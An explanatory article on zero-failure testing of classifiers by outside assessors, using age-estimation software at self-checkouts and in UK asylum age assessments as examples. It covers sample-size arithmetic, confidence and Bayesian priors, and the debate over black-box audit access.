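# Zero-failure testing of algorithms by regulators and other outside assessors

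## What a zero-failure test is

A zero-failure test checks a finished system from the outside. The tester fixes the number of cases in advance, defines the one kind of mistake that counts as a failure, runs the system on every case, and passes it only if no failure occurs. If the system passes, the number of cases sets an upper limit, at a stated level of confidence, on how often it fails. Engineers have long used such tests on products that are expensive to test or that testing destroys. Doctors use the same arithmetic when a treatment has so far harmed nobody. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to binary classifiers, which are programs that sort each case into one of two groups. Its main example is software that checks the age of customers in shops.

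### The terms, at a self-checkout

A supermarket might use software to estimate the age of customers buying alcohol at its self-checkout tills, in a country where buyers must be 18. A camera on the till photographs the customer's face. According to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the system converts the face into a set of numbers and feeds them to a model trained on faces of known ages, which returns an estimated age or age range. If the estimate is high enough, the sale goes through. Otherwise a shop assistant has to check the customer's ID.

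Even the best age-estimation systems are off by about 2.5 years on average for people around 16 to 18, according to Home Office guidance that POST cites, so services that need to keep out under-18s commonly set the cutoff at an estimated age of 25. This cutoff is called the *threshold*, or operating point. The system lets a case through if its score, here the estimated age, is above the threshold.

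A *positive case* is one the system must catch, in this example a customer under 18. "Positive" is used as in medicine, where a positive result means the test detected the condition. A *negative case* is one the system should let through, here an adult. A *missed case* occurs when the software lets a positive case through, for example by estimating that a 17-year-old is 26 and allowing the sale, in which case the shop may have broken the law. A *false alarm* occurs when it stops a negative case, for example by estimating that a 30-year-old is 23, and the customer has to wait a minute for an assistant. The *true negative rate* is the share of adults who get through without a check. If 1,000 adults use the till and the software stops 200 of them, the rate is 80%.

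Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. With a threshold of 30 instead of 25, fewer 17-year-olds get through, but more adults have to wait. Software that sent every customer to the assistant would never miss an under-age buyer, but its true negative rate would be zero.

In a zero-failure test of this software, only a missed case counts as a *failure*. The *failure rate*, *p*, is the probability that the software fails on a case drawn from the population the claim is about, such as all under-18s who try to buy alcohol at this chain's tills. That population excludes adults, so a failure rate of 1% means that one under-age customer in 100 gets through unchecked, whether under-18s make up a tenth of the shop's customers or a thousandth. *Reliability* is one minus the failure rate, or 99% in this example.

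A tester can count failures without knowing how the software estimates age. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021) takes its term for this from software development, where a *black-box test* means running a program on various inputs and observing the results without assuming anything about its internal structure. An assessor can have volunteers stand in front of the camera, or feed in photographs, and record who gets through, without the vendor disclosing its code, weights or training data.

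Different sources label the two mistakes differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes results for individual age-estimation algorithms, and on a results page such as *daon 001*, a 16-year-old judged to be 18 or over counts as a false positive. If under-18s are the positive cases, the same mistake is a missed case, which most texts would call a false negative and which Ivrissimtzis and colleagues call a type I error. Anyone comparing error rates from two reports should first check which group each report treats as positive.

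In England and Wales the example is for now partly hypothetical. Supermarkets have trialled facial age estimation at self-checkouts, but new licensing conditions on digital proof of age do not include it. The conditions took effect on 15 September 2026, according to the law firm TLT's *Digital age verification key considerations for operators* (2026). The shopkeepers' trade body ACS told its members in *Digital Proof of Age for Alcohol* that age estimation cannot support alcohol sales under the new conditions. A month before the conditions took effect, *Home Office provides answers on using digital ID to prove age* (McConvey, 2026) still reported uncertainty about self-checkouts. Online, however, the communications regulator Ofcom accepts facial age estimation as one of several "highly effective" methods.

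### Why a clean record is not a failure rate of zero

Suppose the software misses one under-age customer in 100, and a tester sends 20 under-18s to the till. The software has a 99% chance of stopping each of them and an 82% chance of stopping all 20. So the tester will most likely see a perfect record and be unable to tell this software from software that never misses anyone.

In a longer test with 2,000 under-18s, software that misses one in 100 would let through about 20 of them, and the chance that it lets through none is roughly two in a billion. A clean record therefore all but rules out such software, but not software that misses one in 10,000, which would pass 82% of the time. The table gives the chance of a clean record for several true failure rates, assuming that the cases are independent and that the software is equally likely to fail on each.

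| True failure rate | 20 cases | 200 cases | 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12% | under 0.001% | practically none |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 13% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

Imperfect software can pass a zero-failure test of any length, but a longer test lowers the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record. By convention, this limit is usually the failure rate at which software would pass every case only 5% of the time. It is about 14% for 20 cases and about 0.15% for 2,000.

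Treating an observed zero as a true zero can do real damage. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes an experimental programme that screened newborns for rare metabolic disorders. It had produced about 13,000 correct negative results and no positive ones when Smith's daughter tested positive. If the programme's false-positive rate had been zero, she would certainly have had the disorder. But the disorder affects about one child in 250,000, so even a very low false-positive rate would produce more false positives than true ones. After consulting medical experts, Winkler, Smith and Fryback estimated a false-positive rate of one in 14,000, which made the probability that she had the disorder about 5%.

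The *confidence* of a zero-failure test is one minus the largest chance that a system with a failure rate at or above the claimed limit would pass. Suppose the claim is that the software misses fewer than 5% of under-age customers, and the test uses 60 of them. Software that misses exactly 5% has a 4.6% chance of stopping all 60, and anything worse has a smaller chance, so a pass supports the claim with 95% confidence. The formula that turns a claim into a number of cases comes from the same reasoning. A pass by software that actually exceeds the limit is a *false pass*. No finite test can rule one out, as SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a British manual on reliability testing, warns customers.

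Strictly, 95% confidence describes the test, not the probability that software which has just passed is good enough, although Ivrissimtzis and colleagues come close to defining it that way. If an assessor put 100 programs through the 60-case test and every one of them missed 6% of under-18s, about two would pass, even though neither was good enough. To work out the probability that a given program is good enough, an assessor also has to assume something about how good the programs submitted for testing tend to be.

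A confidence level also means little without the reliability it refers to. Benedict (1968), in *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, calculated that the same five tests without a failure show 90% reliability with 41% confidence, 80% with 67%, or 50% with 97%, as well as any number of combinations in between. A vendor could therefore quote 97% confidence without telling the buyer that it applies to a reliability of only 50%.

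### Where the method comes from

Reliability engineers use the term "success run", which Luko (1997), in *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run*, defines as a series of independent tests without failure. Benedict, who wrote for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, traced the arithmetic behind it to engineers at Western Electric and Bell Telephone in the 1920s. They wanted to inspect a small sample from each incoming shipment of components and judge whether the shipment's quality matched what earlier ones had shown to be practical.

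Benedict's problem was harder. Aerospace ordnance was expensive, often specially designed with no track record, and usable only once, so an item fired in a test could not be flown. Samples were small, and even one failure in a small sample could imply an intolerable failure rate, so tests that allowed no failures were of particular interest. To see whether the telephone engineers' formula still worked without data from earlier shipments, Benedict assumed that before the test every failure rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely. The answer barely changed. It was the same as if the tester had run one more test without a failure. This was reassuring, but it depends on that starting assumption. Winkler and colleagues later showed that other starting assumptions, which statisticians also regard as neutral, can give very different limits when there are no failures.

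In medicine, the question arose from clean records that already existed rather than from designed tests. In 1983 Hanley and Lippman-Hand published *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Their examples included a surgeon with a still-perfect record, a vaccine trial without major side effects and an airline that had never had a fatal accident. For such cases they gave the *rule of three*: if none of N patients suffered the event, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/N.

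One of their examples concerns a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans easier to read. The standard agent is known to cause a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom reacted. The 95% limit on the new agent's risk is therefore 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. The report covers far too few patients to show that the new agent is even as safe. When Winkler and colleagues used the old agent's record as a starting point, the 95% limit fell to 0.11%. An assessor testing a new program with no comparable record has to rely on the count alone.

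Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applying it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the results were still compatible with such injuries in 4 of every 1,000 operations, or in 12 of every 100. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature or even irresponsible to declare a technique the method of choice based on a single series. They also found the rule close to the exact calculation even for 20 patients, where the rule gives 15% and the exact figure is 14%.

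### The 2024 proposal

The statistics were already old when Ivrissimtzis and colleagues wrote their preprint. They asked how to certify age-estimation software when its two kinds of mistake affect different parties. Failing to flag a child raises legal and regulatory issues, while flagging an adult makes the shop less efficient. Most single-number scores for classifiers combine the two mistakes, so someone has to decide, openly or not, how many delayed adults count as much as one child who buys alcohol. They wanted a measure that doesn't require this comparison.

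A zero-failure test addresses the regulator's concern first, by setting an age threshold that no under-18 in the test set can pass. The tester assembles a set of under-18s (positive cases) and adults (negative cases), runs the software on the under-18s, and sets the threshold just above the highest age it gives any of them. If the software estimates that one 16-year-old is 27 and that all the others are younger, the threshold goes just above 27. The tester then runs the software on the adults at the same threshold and reports the true negative rate, which the shop can use to estimate how many of its adult customers will pass without a check. The preprint applies this method to simulated ages, two existing algorithms and guesses made by people.

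The organisers of a 2004 fingerprint-recognition contest had come near the idea by reporting performance at an error rate of zero, but only as one entry in a long list of measures, and the authors found that researchers very rarely report it at all. The authors also point out that adding an under-18 to the test set can only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged, a property that most measures lack. A certifier can therefore build a series of tests, each containing the previous one, and know their order of difficulty before testing any software.

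A classical zero-failure test evaluates a system as submitted, and the system can fail. In this procedure, the threshold is raised until the software passes, so weak software ends up with a high threshold that delays many adults instead of failing. The paper acknowledges that choosing the threshold after the test could make the software look more reliable than it is. Developers could instead name their threshold in advance, but the paper notes that this would require a well-defined process for handling software that does not pass. The paper also uses the standard sample-size formula only as a rule of thumb and makes no strong claim about reliability or confidence, because the formula assumes that the software is equally likely to fail on every under-18, when a 17-year-old is easier to mistake for an adult than a 12-year-old.

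Two of the four authors, Ioannis Ivrissimtzis and Shauna Concannon, worked in the computer science department at Durham University. The other two, Matthew Houliston and Graham Roberts, worked at Serve Legal, a company that sells compliance testing. Serve Legal describes itself as the UK's leading ID testing company and reports more than 150,000 audits a year for retailers, leisure operators and broadcasters. The preprint discloses the commercial aim of offering this kind of testing to developers of age-estimation software. By January 2025 the company was promoting a certification service with a purpose-built set of test data, and the partnership with Durham gave that service academic backing, according to *Serve Legal aims to fill compliance testing gaps for age estimation, liveness* in the trade publication Biometric Update. This commercial interest is a reason to look harder at the parts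 of the method that rest on the tester's judgement, above all the choice of which faces go into the test. It doesn't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can check.

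## When an outside assessor should choose this test

A trading standards officer, or a supermarket choosing between vendors, may only be given the chance to try a vendor's software. A zero-failure test suits an assessor in that position if the system is finished and one kind of mistake matters far more than the other. The assessor must also know the right answer for every test case, and the claim being tested must be about how often the system fails, not why.

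### What an assessor gains

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes several practical advantages of auditing a system through its inputs and outputs. The vendor keeps its trade secrets. The assessor can test the system before anyone relies on it, including in situations that have not yet come up. The same test works on every product that takes the same kind of input, so a regulator could run one set of photographs through software from five vendors and would not need a new test when one of them redesigned its model.

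Cen and Alur add that software is easier to test this way than people are. A hiring manager who knows an auditor is watching may judge a pile of applications more fairly than usual. Software will answer thousands of queries, but an auditor still has to make sure that the system under test behaves like the one customers will meet. Cen and Alur acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper, so their claim that software's answers are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice is too strong.

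A zero-failure result is also easy to explain. Anyone can understand that 600 under-18s went to the till and the software stopped them all. If the tester had allowed two misses, an outsider could not tell whether the tester was tolerating mistakes to keep queues short or allowing for two bad photographs. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues prefer a limit of zero for this reason. One bad photograph can then decide the result, but they accept this because testing age-estimation software is cheap and easy to repeat.

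The test also spares the regulator from having to decide how bad each kind of mistake is relative to the other. Suppose one vendor's software misses 1 in 1,000 under-18s and stops 300 in 1,000 adults, while a rival's misses 5 and stops 150. On 1,000 people from each group, the rival makes 155 mistakes against 301, so its overall accuracy is better, but only because accuracy treats an under-age sale and a minute's wait as equally bad. The same problem can be harder to see in more elaborate scores. The "area under the curve", for example, summarises performance over every possible threshold. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues cite the statistician David Hand's objection that the relative weight it gives the two mistakes depends on the software under test.

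A zero-failure test treats the two mistakes separately, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between them. If a regulator demands 1,500 cases without a failure instead of 60, the threshold may have to rise, and the regulator would then be accepting longer queues in return for a lower limit on under-age sales. The regulator can defend that limit, though, without saying how many minutes of waiting one under-age sale is worth.

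A less obvious advantage of this test is where it places the burden of proof. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The law requires statistically significant results but, as Cen and Alur point out, does not specify what the auditor should presume. If the auditor presumes that a tool complies and has to prove otherwise, an employer benefits from releasing as little data as possible.

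The same would happen at the till. Suppose an auditor presumes that the software misses at most 5% of under-18s, as claimed, and tests it on only ten of them. If two get through, the result is still not significant at the usual 5% level, because software that misses exactly 5% would miss two or more out of ten about 9% of the time. A zero-failure test starts from the opposite presumption, so the vendor has to show that the software is good enough. Ten results without a miss are weak evidence of that, so a vendor who wants a certificate has a reason to help find more cases.

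### Why developers need other tests as well

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of testing. In *debug testing*, the tester picks inputs that seem likely to cause failures, so that the developer can find and fix the faults. In *operational testing*, the tester draws inputs with the same frequencies as in ordinary use and waits for failures to occur. A zero-failure test is operational if its cases are a fair sample of the population the claim covers.

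One of their worked examples shows how far the two aims can diverge. A program fails on 1.5% of ordinary inputs. One large fault causes failures on 1% of inputs, and five small faults cause failures on 0.1% each. The developer can run six tests and wants to reduce the failure rate to 1% or less, which means fixing either the large fault or all five small ones.

Six operational tests will most likely find nothing, and the program reaches the target only 6% of the time. A debug tester might instead aim one test at each fault, with a 50% chance of hitting each small one and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. This tester finds at least one fault 97% of the time, but the program reaches the target only 4% of the time. On average, debug testing still leaves the program slightly better, with a failure rate of 1.24% against 1.44% after operational testing. If the debug tester were certain to hit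 every small fault, the program would always reach the target.

Frankl and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, and they do not tell developers to give up debug testing, which can improve a program far more when the tester's hunches are good. But they caution regulators that debug testing cannot demonstrate the reliability a program has actually reached. The tester picks inputs that seem likely to cause failures, so the results don't show how often the program will fail in use.

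A pass on a zero-failure test reveals no faults and is a poor measure of progress. Software that misses 2% of under-18s has a 30% chance of passing a 60-case test, and software that misses 1% has a 55% chance. So if a developer halves the failure rate from 2% to 1% and tests both versions on fresh cases, the old version will pass and the new one will fail about 13% of the time.

A single failure doesn't help the developer much either. If the software judges one 16-year-old to be 27, the cause could be the lighting, the make-up or a shortage of similar faces in the training data. The developer can train the software on that photograph, but Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that training on problem cases can leave the underlying fault in place and introduce new ones.

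Developers can still use the test set. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compare a carefully chosen set to an *acceptance test*, the check that a finished product must pass before a buyer takes it. They add that the set could serve earlier in development as a *requirements specification*, a statement of what the product must do. The developer would receive under-18 faces and the rule that the software must stop every one. But a developer who has worked with those faces can tune the software to them, so passing on the same faces is weak evidence that the software will stop other under-18s. The assessor therefore needs new faces for the final test.

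### How much access an audit needs

Researchers disagree about whether seeing a model's inputs and outputs is enough for outside auditors. Cen and Alur argue that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access, which lets the auditor query the trained model and see its outputs. They find that access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's untrained design is not enough on its own, because the same data, procedure or design can produce models that behave quite differently.

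Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An AI system can receive too many inputs for an auditor to try them all, so auditors choose inputs by rules of thumb and can easily miss rare failures, such as those caused by an image designed to fool the system or a hidden trigger planted during training. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which small changes to a photograph would alter the output most. Training data, documents and the developer's own test results can also show where to look. Casper and colleagues think vendors can allow this safely, for instance by hosting auditors on their premises, much as nuclear sites host international inspectors. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public or a regulator false confidence.

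The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions, show whether the developer followed good practice, or provide everything an injured person may need for a legal remedy. They differ from Casper and colleagues mainly in being less ready to ask for more access. They think the claim under test should determine any further access, and that access to the whole training process is often unnecessary.

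An outside assessor should start with the claim being tested, because a zero-failure test suits claims about how often a system fails across a population, and other claims need other evidence. Casper and colleagues write that a limited number of queries to a black-box system can never guarantee anything without further assumptions. A zero-failure test assumes that the cases are a random sample of the population in the claim. If they are, the outputs are enough to put a limit on the failure rate. Cen and Alur reach a similar view of the New York law, which concerns the rates at which software selects different groups.

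| Claim about the software | What a clean result shows | What else the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| It misses fewer than 1% of under-18s at these tills | Supports the claim, if there are enough representative cases | Assurance that the vendor did not train on the test faces |
| No under-18 can fool it with make-up or an altered image | Very little, though one miss would disprove the claim | The weights, to search for inputs that cause failures |
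| It judges the face and not the background of the photograph | Little | The weights and the training data |
| The vendor took reasonable care in building it | Almost nothing | Design documents, training records and internal test results |

The dispute therefore matters most when someone uses a result from the first row to support a claim in another row. A regulator who certifies that software rarely misses ordinary under-age customers has good black-box evidence for that claim. If the certificate also implies that a determined 16-year-old can't fool the software, the objections of Casper and colleagues apply in full.

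### Testing a model or testing how it was made

A vendor's claim that its "technology" misses fewer than 5% of under-18s could refer to one particular model or to the procedure the vendor uses to train its models. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) shows that claims about the procedure are much harder to test.

An assessor only needs cases that a fixed model has not seen in training to test that model, but testing the training procedure means finding out how well its models do on average across all the training sets the procedure might have received. Luo and Barber describe a simple way to do this. The assessor divides the available data into batches, trains a new model on all but one case in each batch, and tests that model on the remaining case, so each batch gives one success or failure.

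The arithmetic is then the same as in an ordinary zero-failure test, but each result requires its own training set. Suppose the claim is that models from this procedure are wrong on fewer than 5% of new faces. Sixty results without a failure are enough to support that claim with 95% confidence. If the procedure trains each model on 100,000 faces, the tester needs about six million faces, compared with 60 for a fixed model.

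Luo and Barber proved that no black-box test that has to be valid for every training procedure and every population can do much better than this, even by reusing data. For example, if a tester has only one case more than the procedure needs for training, and wants to show that the procedure does better than tossing a coin, a test that wrongly approves a bad procedure at most 5% of the time can approve even a perfect one only about 10% of the time. This limit holds even if the tester can run the training procedure as often as desired, which a shop or regulator usually can't. Assuming that removing one training example changes the model's performance only slightly does not help much. For the assumption to help, the change has to be so small that all the resulting models perform almost equally well, and then testing one of them is enough.

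Results in the 2024 proposal suggest that the difference matters for age estimation. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared three models from the same training method, which differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights. They set each model's threshold to stop all 1,550 under-18s in the test set. One model let through 36% of adults aged 25 to 49, another 23% and the third only 9%. A shop that bought the third model based on the first one's results would have turned away many more adults than it expected. A certificate should therefore name the exact version tested, and a retrained model needs a test of its own.

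### A hard case: the ages of asylum seekers

The UK Home Office plans to use age-estimation software on asylum seekers who arrive without documents and say they are under 18. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) reports that officers currently treat such a person as a child unless two of them independently conclude that the person looks and behaves like someone significantly over 18. The person cannot appeal against this first decision and can only seek judicial review.

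A mistake in either direction can do serious harm. If officers class a child as an adult, the child goes into adult accommodation, may face detention, and loses safeguards such as the presence of a responsible adult at the asylum interview. POST notes that an adult classed as a child may be a danger to the children in the same accommodation. The Home Office's guide *Facial age estimation* (29 May 2026) says that adults sometimes claim to be children to avoid removal.

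In early November 2026, Jha described a timetable of testing through 2026 and use at the border in 2027. The software's supplier is the German company Cognitec Systems, and the Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the testing independently. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan. According to the immigration-law site EIN, a coalition of children's and refugee organisations accepts that such software could help with first decisions but warns of problems. In October the campaign group Foxglove complained in *Email Shabana Mahmood* that the Home Secretary was refusing to publish the official impact assessments.

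Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom in the Netherlands, obtained an internal Home Office evaluation from April 2025 that covered seven algorithms. Even the best supplier's software judged the average 17-year-old to be over 18. For girls from sub-Saharan Africa, its estimates were off by 4.6 years on average. People from that region were the largest group facing age assessments in 2025. Lighthouse Reports could not establish whether this supplier was Cognitec.

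It did find separate results for Cognitec in NIST's published tests. On webcam photographs taken by immigration officers, Cognitec's software classified more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults. Even on better photographs from immigration interviews, it classified more than a third as adults. (The two-thirds figure comes from the NIST data, although Jha attributes it to the leaked evaluation.) Across all of NIST's photo collections, the software classified more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, and less than a quarter of Eastern European ones.

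Officers make many mistakes without any software. POST reports that 17% of the people officers first judged to be adults in the second half of 2025 turned out to be children. This figure isn't comparable with the two-thirds above, because it is the share of "adult" decisions that were wrong, whereas the software figure is the share of 16-year-olds the software misjudged. Neither figure shows whether officers would do better or worse with the software's help.

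If under-18s are the positive cases, as in the shop, Cognitec's software with a threshold of 18 would fail a zero-failure test almost immediately. At its error rate for webcam photographs, it has less than a 4% chance of getting three 16-year-olds right in a row. The 2024 procedure would raise the threshold until no child in the test set came out as an adult. That protects children but also treats more adults as children. Those adults would wait a minute for an assistant in a shop, but in the asylum system some of them would live among children, and the test would not limit how many.

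A higher threshold would not treat all groups alike either. With a threshold of 18, Cognitec's software classes West African 16-year-olds as adults at more than twice the rate for Eastern European 16-year-olds. With a threshold of 24, the rate is more than ten times as high, although the software makes fewer such mistakes overall. A threshold high enough for West African children would be higher than most other groups need, and an assessor whose test set included too few West African children could miss the problem.

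A one-sided test has some merit even here, because the current policy already gives young people the benefit of the doubt. But a government that also wants to limit the number of adults among children needs a second claim and a second test. It could set two thresholds, an upper one that no child scored above in testing and a lower one that no adult scored below. The software would class people above the upper threshold as adults and people below the lower one as children. Social workers would fully assess everyone in between. With errors as large as these, that could be most of the people whose age is in dispute.

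Both tests would need photographs of people whose true ages are known. These are hard to get because the people whose ages are in question arrive without documents, and later official assessments of their age can also be wrong. Most of the 2.5 million images in the leaked evaluation were visa and residence-permit photographs. Only about 500 people in the evaluation had photographs from their first encounter with officials, when decisions about age usually arise, and those photographs were routinely worse than later ones of the same people.

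Finally, the software is not supposed to decide anyone's age. The Home Office's guide calls it a "supplementary tool" for officers, according to Winson (2026) in *Home Office unveils plans to implement facial age estimation technology at border*. An officer may ignore a wrong estimate, or trust it and overrule a correct first impression. To find out whether the software helps, an assessor would have to compare officers' decisions with and without it and count the mistakes in both directions.

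## Choosing the claim and calculating the number of cases

The assessor has to write down the claim before anyone collects photographs. For the supermarket, it might read: "Version 3.2 of this software, with its threshold at 25, lets through fewer than 0.1% of the under-18s who try to buy alcohol at our tills, with 95% confidence." A formula gives the number of cases needed for that failure rate and confidence level, but it can't correct a claim about the wrong population.

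*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app whose makers claim 99.8% accuracy in detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that labelled everyone healthy could score about as well. If the claim covers only people who have melanoma, that program fails on the first case.

### From the claim to a number

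Suppose the software lets through a share *p* of under-18s, so that it stops any one of them with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, meaning that a failure on one customer makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely, the software stops two in a row with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all N of them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The assessor wants software at the claimed limit to have only a small chance of passing. At confidence c, that chance must be at most 1 − c:

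(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 1 − c

Software that is worse than the limit has an even smaller chance, so the condition covers every system that ought to fail. Taking logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − c). The logarithm of a number below one is negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality:

N ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 5% at 95% confidence, ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln 0.95 is −0.0513, so N must be at least 58.4. The assessor has to round up to 59, because software that fails 5% of the time would pass a 58-case test 5.1% of the time. The table gives the result for five limits, along with the approximation 3/p.

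| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Cases at 95% confidence | 3/p | Cases at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 600 | 919 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 1,500 | 2,301 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,603 |

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues used limits of 5%, 0.5% and 0.2%, and rounded the numbers of cases up further to 60, 600 and 1,500. That let them take equal numbers of simulated customers from each year of age between 12 and 17.

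Dividing the limit by ten multiplies the number of cases by about ten. At 95% confidence, a limit of 0.01% takes 29,956 cases, and testing alone soon becomes impractical below that. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about half as many cases again, and it cuts the largest chance of a false pass from one in 20 to one in 100.

Hardware engineers can sometimes test fewer items by testing each one for longer. *Sample size required for no failures*, a documentation page for the Python package reliability, gives an example with LEDs. To show 99.9% reliability over the planned lifetime, a tester needs 2,995 LEDs without a failure, but only 999 if each one runs for three lifetimes. This doesn't work for age-estimation software. If a program always gives the same answer for the same photograph, testing that photograph again adds no information, so the assessor has to find all 2,995 cases.

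### Does every case have to be equally hard?

If the assessor picks customers at random from the population in the claim, each pick has the same chance of being a failure, even though some under-18s pass for adults more easily than others. The concern raised in the 2024 proposal about this variation is therefore only partly justified.

If the assessor instead fixes the number of customers of each age, differences in failure rate between ages make the test harder to pass. For example, a test might use 60 under-18s, ten of each age from 12 to 17. Software that lets through 30% of 17-year-olds and nobody younger has an average failure rate of 5% on this mix. It passes only if it stops all ten 17-year-olds, which happens 2.8% of the time. Software that let through 5% at every age would pass 4.6% of the time.

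The main risk is that the mix of ages in the test doesn't match that of under-age customers at the tills, a mismatch the formula doesn't reveal. Twelve-year-olds rarely try to buy alcohol. If half of the under-age customers are 17, the same software lets through 15% of all under-age customers, three times the rate the test was designed to detect.

### The rule of three and the exact limit

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. For example, ln 0.999 is −0.0010005. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the formula simplifies to N ≈ 3/p. An assessor who already has N cases without a failure can use p ≈ 3/N to find the upper limit on p. At 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and at 99% it becomes 4.6.

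Both approximations are conservative, so the rule always gives a higher limit than the exact calculation. With 60 clean cases the difference is trivial, 5% against 4.9%. With ten it is 30% against 26%, and with two the rule gives an impossible 150%.

To find the exact limit, the assessor solves the original equation for p instead of N, which gives one minus the Nth root of 0.05. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson limit, after a general method that also works when there have been failures. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) applies it to software that looks for AI-written text, where a failure means flagging a document that a person wrote. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than 0.1% of the time, an auditor needs 2,995 human-written documents without a false flag, the same number as in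 the till example.

The assessor should use a one-sided 95% upper limit. Most statistics packages return a two-sided interval when asked for a 95% confidence interval. This reserves half of the 5% for a lower limit, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence. For 2,995 clean cases, that upper limit is 0.123%, and a vendor who has met the 0.1% claim appears to have missed it.

### What 95% confidence means

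The probability that software meets the claim after passing also depends on what vendors submit, so a pass alone does not make that probability 95%. People commonly read a pass that way, and Ivrissimtzis and colleagues come close to doing so.

Suppose vendors submit 1,000 programs to a 2,995-case test of the 0.1% claim. The good programs miss one under-18 in 10,000 and pass 74% of the time. The bad ones miss just over one in 1,000 and pass just under 5% of the time.

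| Programs submitted | Good programs that pass | Bad programs that pass | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 good, 100 bad | 667 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 500 good, 500 bad | 371 | 25 | 6% |
| 100 good, 900 bad | 74 | 45 | 38% |

The test has 95% confidence in all three rows. It is useful even in the last row, where it stops about 855 of the 900 bad programs. But a shop in that row that assumed a 5% chance of having bought a bad program would greatly underestimate the risk.

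Mandap and colleagues correctly explain that the guarantee applies to repeated audits of a fixed size, and that the limit does not give the probability of any particular failure rate. A careful certificate could therefore say, "Software that misses 0.1% or more of under-18s would have had at most a 5% chance of this result." This wording is clumsier than "we are 95% sure", but it is true whatever the other vendors submitted.

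### The probability that the claim is true

An assessor who wants the probability that the claim is true can use Bayesian statistics, which requires a *prior*, a statement of how likely each failure rate was before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, Benedict's assumption that every failure rate is equally likely.

With a uniform prior, each possible failure rate p has a weight of (1 − p)ᴺ after N clean cases, which is its chance of producing that result. The probability that the software is worse than the claim is the sum of the weights above the claimed limit, divided by the sum of all the weights. This equals (1 − p)ᴺ⁺¹, where p is now the limit. The 1 in the exponent is Benedict's additional clean test. With this formula, 2,994 clean cases are enough for a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

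The common reading of confidence is therefore right, give or take one case, only for someone who believes the uniform prior. Few people would believe it about a commercial product, because it gives the software an even chance of missing more than half of all under-18s and only one chance in 1,000 of meeting the 0.1% claim.

The uniform prior's pessimism makes a pass more convincing. Nearly all the bad programs it allows for have such high failure rates that they would almost certainly fail a long test. Programs that narrowly miss the standard are much more likely to pass, which is why the last row of the table looks so much worse.

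*Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration*, a doctoral thesis at Durham (Rahrouh, 2005), studies how much the prior matters. Its priors can be read as the results of an imaginary earlier test. The uniform prior corresponds to one failure and one success in that test. Rahrouh argues for one failure and no successes, which gives exactly the same number of cases as the standard formula.

The number of imaginary successes affects the result much less than the number of imaginary failures. In one of Rahrouh's examples, a system has completed 20 tasks without a failure. With one imaginary failure and no imaginary successes, the probability that it will complete the next five is 80%. Adding ten imaginary successes raises this only to 86%. With no imaginary successes, the probability is 65% for two imaginary failures and 98% for a tenth of a failure.

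Rahrouh points out that any number of clean cases, however small, is sufficient under some prior. A vendor who may choose the prior can therefore meet any claim. The required number of cases varies widely even among respectable priors. For the 0.1% claim, a prior of half a failure and half a success, another that statisticians often treat as neutral, would cut the test from 2,995 cases to about 1,900. A prior of two failures and no successes would raise it to about 4,700.

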